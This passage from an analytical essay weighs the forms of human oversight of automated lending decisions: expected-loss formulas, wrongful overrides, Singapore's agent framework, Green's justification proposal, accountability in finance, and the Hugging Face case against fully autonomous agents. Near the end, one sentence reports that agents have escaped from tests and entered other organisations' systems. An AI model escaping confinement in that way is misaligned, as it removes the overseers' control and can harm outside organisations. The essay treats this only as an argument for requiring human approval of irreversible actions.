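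The company can also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether involving a person is feasible. The framework says it isn't feasible in high-speed trading. This makes the matrix more flexible than Canada's scoring, but also easier to manipulate. The lender's model is wrong on 2% of files. One manager might call that a low probability, while another might object that it means 200 people a month. The framework gives no threshold to settle this.

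The lender also has to decide whether to count the clerk's corrections when it estimates the probability of a wrong decision. If she catches half the errors, 1% of applicants get a wrong decision because of the model, instead of 2%. A lender that used the 1% figure could conclude that the risk was low enough to do without her, but removing her would return the rate to 2%. The safer method is to rate the system without its overseer first and then choose the oversight.

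In January 2026, Singapore added a voluntary framework for AI agents that doesn't produce a score. Under the framework, companies should first assess how much harm an agent could do, considering what data and systems it can reach and whether its actions can be reversed. They should also assess how likely that harm is, which depends partly on the agent's autonomy. They should then limit the agent's tools, access and freedom to choose its own steps before it starts work, and set checkpoints where a person must approve actions such as making a payment, deleting data or doing something unusual for that agent. Finally, they should divide responsibility among managers, developers, security staff and users, and agree in contracts what outside suppliers must do.

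For example, the lender could let an agent read credit records but not change them, require a loan officer's approval for every refusal, and name the manager who answers for the agent. None of these measures would replace the others. The officer's approval doesn't protect against an agent that can alter the records she relies on, and naming a manager doesn't stop a payment. The framework also advises companies to check whether their approvals still work, because people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. The framework's weakness is that companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

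### Expected loss in euros

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula that doesn't rely on points:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails on a decision. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm, given the level of automation A. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm when harm occurs. Srivastava and Sah show that, if every failed output that takes effect does harm, P(H | F, A) is the share of failures that nobody stops. A company can estimate that share by testing its staff.

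To calculate A, Srivastava and Sah rate three things from 0 to 1: how much of the decision the machine makes, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect failures. They take the highest score because a single weakness can let a failure through. The lender's clerk has to approve each decision, which scores 0.5. Suppose she can easily override the machine, which scores 0.1, but rarely notices mistakes, which scores 0.9. The lender's A is then 0.9, whereas an average would be 0.5 and hide the problem. They leave to future research how A affects the share of failures that cause harm.

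The loan example needs only the share itself. Assume that each uncaught error costs someone €4,000, whether the applicant or the lender. The model fails on 2% of 10,000 files. The careful clerk from the earlier test catches half of those failures, and the clerk who picks files at random catches about three of the 200:

| Oversight | Failures that take effect | Expected loss per file | Expected loss per month |
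|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk | 50% | 0.02 × 0.5 × €4,000 = €40 | €400,000 |
| Random clerk | 98.5% | 0.02 × 0.985 × €4,000 = €78.80 | €788,000 |
| No clerk | 100% | 0.02 × 1 × €4,000 = €80 | €800,000 |

By this calculation, even the random clerk is worth having if she costs less than €12,000 a month. But Srivastava and Sah assume that harm occurs only when the system fails, so the formula ignores correct recommendations that a person wrongly overrides. Including them requires a second term:

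P(no failure) × P(wrongful override | no failure) × average severity

If a wrongful override also costs €4,000, the order changes:

| Oversight | Loss from uncaught errors | Loss from wrongful overrides | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk | €400,000 | €200,000 (50 files) | €600,000 |
| Random clerk | €788,000 | €588,000 (147 files) | €1,376,000 |
| No clerk | €800,000 | €0 | €800,000 |

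Excluding her salary, the random clerk now costs €576,000 a month more than having no clerk, but a regulator using the original formula would have approved of her.

The omission could also change the result of Srivastava and Sah's credit example. Their lender handles 1,000 applications a month, with a 3% failure rate and an average loss of $50,000 per failure. Without much oversight, 85% of failures take effect and cost $1,275,000. With human review, only 15% do, which saves $1,050,000 for $100,000 in staff costs. This assumes that reviewers catch 85% of failures, which is better than people managed in most of the experiments on wrong AI advice. If reviewers caught half, the saving would be $525,000. If they also wrongly overrode 1% of the 970 correct outputs, at $50,000 each, they would cause $485,000 of new losses and reduce the saving to $40,000 before staff costs. A wrongful override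 would still cost this lender money, though probably less than $50,000, since that figure includes fines and legal costs.

The formula has other limits. It assumes that the failure rate doesn't depend on the level of automation, though Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that a highly automated firm might test its software more, or less. They have not tested the model on real incidents. They do apply it to Knight Capital's trading failure, but they work backwards from the firm's actual loss to a 98% probability of failure. A single incident can't establish that probability.

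The formula doesn't include accountability. Accountability could reduce the severity of harm if victims could get errors corrected quickly, or lower the failure rate if managers feared the consequences, but someone would have to estimate both effects.

### Trading one safeguard for another

Because the formula multiplies its terms, a decrease in one can offset an increase in another. If the lender bought a better model that was wrong on 1% of files and dismissed the clerk, its expected loss would be €400,000 a month, the same as with the old model and the careful clerk. Counting wrongful overrides, it would be €200,000 better off. So for everyday errors, a more accurate model can replace a person who checks each file.

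It can't replace someone who can stop the system. Suppose a faulty update raises the error rate to 20%. If nobody notices for a month, the lender makes 2,000 errors, which cost €8 million. If a manager notices and stops the model after two working days, the lender makes about 200, which cost €800,000. Losses in an average month don't reflect this difference, so a rating based on them will undervalue the manager.

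Accountability is a poor substitute for either of the other two when few people complain. If the lender wrongly refuses 100 applicants and corrects eight of those refusals after complaints, it avoids at most €32,000 of the €400,000 in losses. Oversight doesn't replace accountability either, because even the careful clerk lets 100 errors through each month, and the people affected need someone to correct those errors.

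Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class just by requiring human involvement. The provider has to supply oversight as well as good data and documentation. The *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, calls for stricter oversight as risk rises. High-risk processing needs formal and fail-safe oversight, while lighter methods may be enough elsewhere.

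The best argument for making oversight compulsory is that nobody knows in advance how a system will fail. A lender can measure how often its model misreads ordinary payslips, but not how the model will treat a kind of income that didn't exist when the supplier trained it. A human reviewer might notice that something is odd. But the law can more easily make a lender employ a reviewer than make that reviewer effective, and one who decides at random would do more damage than having no reviewer. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists as a common wrong assumption the belief that people and machines work better together. A compulsory reviewer is therefore worth having only if the lender must also test what the reviewer catches and what they wrongly reject.

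### Justifying a system before using it

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. In 2022 he went further and proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

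Green's proposal would reverse the burden of proof. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a provider plans oversight for a system it already intends to sell. Under the proposal, an agency that wanted to use a model to score applicants for public loans would have to show, perhaps by planting errors, that its officers could catch the model's mistakes. If they couldn't, the agency would have to change the process or give up the model. Canada's directive partly meets this standard, with its published assessment and outside review. But its questionnaire gives points for having safeguards, and a department can fill it in without measuring whether they work.

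Canada's experience also shows why Green's proposal might disappoint. The agency that wants the system writes the justification for it. The benefits model's assessment got through with two contradictory answers, and Robodebt's misleading proposal got through the Australian cabinet. Public review can't correct a false statement that nobody outside the agency can check. Delay can also cause harm, since people waiting among 1.7 million unprocessed recalculations may be getting the wrong benefit too. Green's demand for evidence is still sound, and it would be easier to adopt than the public vote. Canada could add a question about what share of planted errors officers catch, and give no points for an answer that isn't based on a test.

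### Making someone answer for the whole system

Financial regulators put more emphasis on who is responsible for the whole arrangement than on who checks each output. Since May 2024, the Bank of England has expected banks that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements to put a senior manager in charge of managing the risks of all their models. It expects closer scrutiny of the more important models but doesn't ask for a person to approve each result. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, took a similar position on outside suppliers in 2023. A bank, its board and its senior managers remain responsible for any service the bank buys.

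This approach suits an industry in which software often acts too fast for anyone to approve its actions first. It also lets someone who can compare the safeguards choose between them. The lender's clerk can't buy a better model or hire nine colleagues, but her manager can. If regulators hold the manager accountable for the result, the manager has a reason to choose whichever safeguard works best.

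But a manager can only choose well if she understands the system. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 84% of firms said they had someone accountable for their approach to AI, but 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. A manager's overall accountability also covers only her own firm. Suppose 20 lenders buy the same model and it wrongly scores everyone with seasonal income. Each manager might reasonably decide that her own lender's losses are tolerable, even though all 20 lenders refuse the same seasonal worker. The Financial Stability Board warned in 2024 that widespread use of the same models and suppliers could make firms behave alike. No manager is responsible for the combined effect across firms, so a supervisor has to look for it.

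### Ruling out full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued in February 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They describe a scale that runs from programs in which the model has no influence on what happens next to agents that write and run new code by themselves. They argue that the risk to people rises as users hand over more control, because errors in one step carry over into later ones and nobody is in a position to stop them. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed thousands of Soviet missiles on their way and people recognised the mistake by comparing the warning with other systems.

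On this view, no amount of accountability makes up for the lack of a human overseer. The argument is convincing for a nuclear launch, because nobody would be left to hold anyone to account. It applies less strongly to any other harm that money can't repair.

A ban on agents that can write and run their own code is less convincing as a rule for all software. Such an agent may be unable to harm anyone if it is confined to a sealed test environment, while a very simple program with access to benefit payments can ruin thousands of people. Robodebt, for example, did its damage by averaging people's incomes. Coding agents now routinely write and run programs without approval for each step, so the ban would also cover everyday tools. Limits on what an agent can access, as in Singapore's framework, target the harm more directly. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that these limits fail too. Agents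 have already escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems, which is a good reason to require approval for irreversible actions, even when an agent is supposed to be confined.

### Liability as evidence of oversight

In Bauer's model, described earlier, a supplier promises to pay customers if its oversight fails. The promise is supposed to show that the oversight is real, because a supplier without real oversight would find the promise too expensive.

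The size of the promise depends on the chance of proving a failure. Bauer adds that this chance falls when the customer checks the work with an AI built on the same model, since both AIs may make the same mistake. Suppose the customer could normally prove 60% of failures but misses a third of those because of the shared model. The chance falls to 40%, so a loss of €4,000 requires a promise of €4,000 ÷ 0.4 = €10,000, or 2.5 times the loss.

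Whether a court would enforce such a promise depends on the country. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2015, English law has allowed an agreed payment to exceed the loss if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. According to Bauer, keeping skilled people available could be such an interest, but courts will recognise it only if customers can tell which suppliers do this, and customers can tell only if courts enforce large promises. The market can therefore settle in either of two states. With the values Bauer chose for England, it moves towards large enforceable promises if people initially expect courts to allow more than about 1.77 times the loss, and towards plain compensation if they expect less.

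Bauer has a commercial interest through the compliance firm mentioned earlier and a practitioner's book that draws on this research. Businesses that believed the argument would have more reason to pay for advice on such contracts. Bauer discloses both interests, and they don't make the mathematics wrong.

More seriously, the promise may not reveal what Bauer wants it to. Suppose one supplier's model makes 200 errors a month and its overseers catch half, while another's makes 100 and nobody checks them. Each leaves 100 errors, of which customers can prove 40, so a promise to pay €10,000 per proven error costs either supplier €400,000 a month. A customer can learn from the promise that few provable errors get through, but not whether anyone is checking. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but not when someone has to stop a faulty update. The money also goes to the lender that bought the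 service. A rejected applicant gets none of it, and if nobody investigates the refusal, it won't be among the 40 provable errors.
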